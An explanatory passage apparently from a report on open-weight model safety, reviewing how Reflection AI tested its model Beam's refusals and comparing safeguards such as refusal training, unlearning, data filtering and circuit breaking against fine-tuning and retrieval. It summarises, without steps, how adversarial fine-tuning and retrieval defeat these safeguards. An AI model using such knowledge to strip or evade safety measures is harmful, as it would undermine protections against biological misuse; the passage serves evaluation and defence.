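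Beam's protection against biological misuse therefore depends largely on its refusals. Reflection AI tested these against jailbreaks, hostile instructions and an automated attacker, and checked that they survive compression of the weights. Its safety section reports no test of fine-tuning, harmless or hostile, although the company recommends Beam "as a base model for fine-tuning". Reflection AI rates the biological risk as limited partly because comparable open models already exist, which may be true but doesn't show how well Beam's safeguards last.

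*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to assess open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning, but acknowledges that nobody knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that tests also cover other changes, such as pruning a model or merging it with another, and finds that off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range of changes.

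These worst-case tests measure what a model can do once its refusals are gone, which matters for weapons, but they would still miss a common problem. A hospital that fine-tunes a chatbot on appointment notes, for example, needs to know how often the chatbot will still refuse to give a distressed patient dangerous advice. Developers could estimate this by fine-tuning their own model on a few ordinary datasets before release and publishing the refusal rates.

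### The safeguards compared

The entries below draw on different models, attacks and measures, so they describe typical failures but can't be used to rank the safeguards by how quickly they fail. "Retrieval" means supplying the missing information in the prompt or through a search tool.

| Safeguard | Benign fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | Retrieval | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Usually weakens it, from barely to severely | Can remove it almost completely | The model may refuse to use the text, as long as its refusals last | Cheap for whoever controls the model; a few safety examples may be enough |
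| Unlearning a finished model | Often brings much of the knowledge back | Usually brings it back quickly | Circuit breaking blocks use of the text until somebody fine-tunes the model | Adding back the saved weight change restores part of the effect |
| Data filtering | Does not bring the knowledge back | Teaches it again, given suitable text; estimates of the amount vary widely, and *DETER* raised it more than 20-fold in its largest model by adding gradient ascent | No protection | None needed after benign fine-tuning; fixing the filter itself means retraining |
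| Filtering and circuit breaking | The filtered knowledge should stay out, but the circuit breaking may fail | Little better than filtering alone | Blocked until somebody fine-tunes the model | A provider can reapply the circuit breaking |
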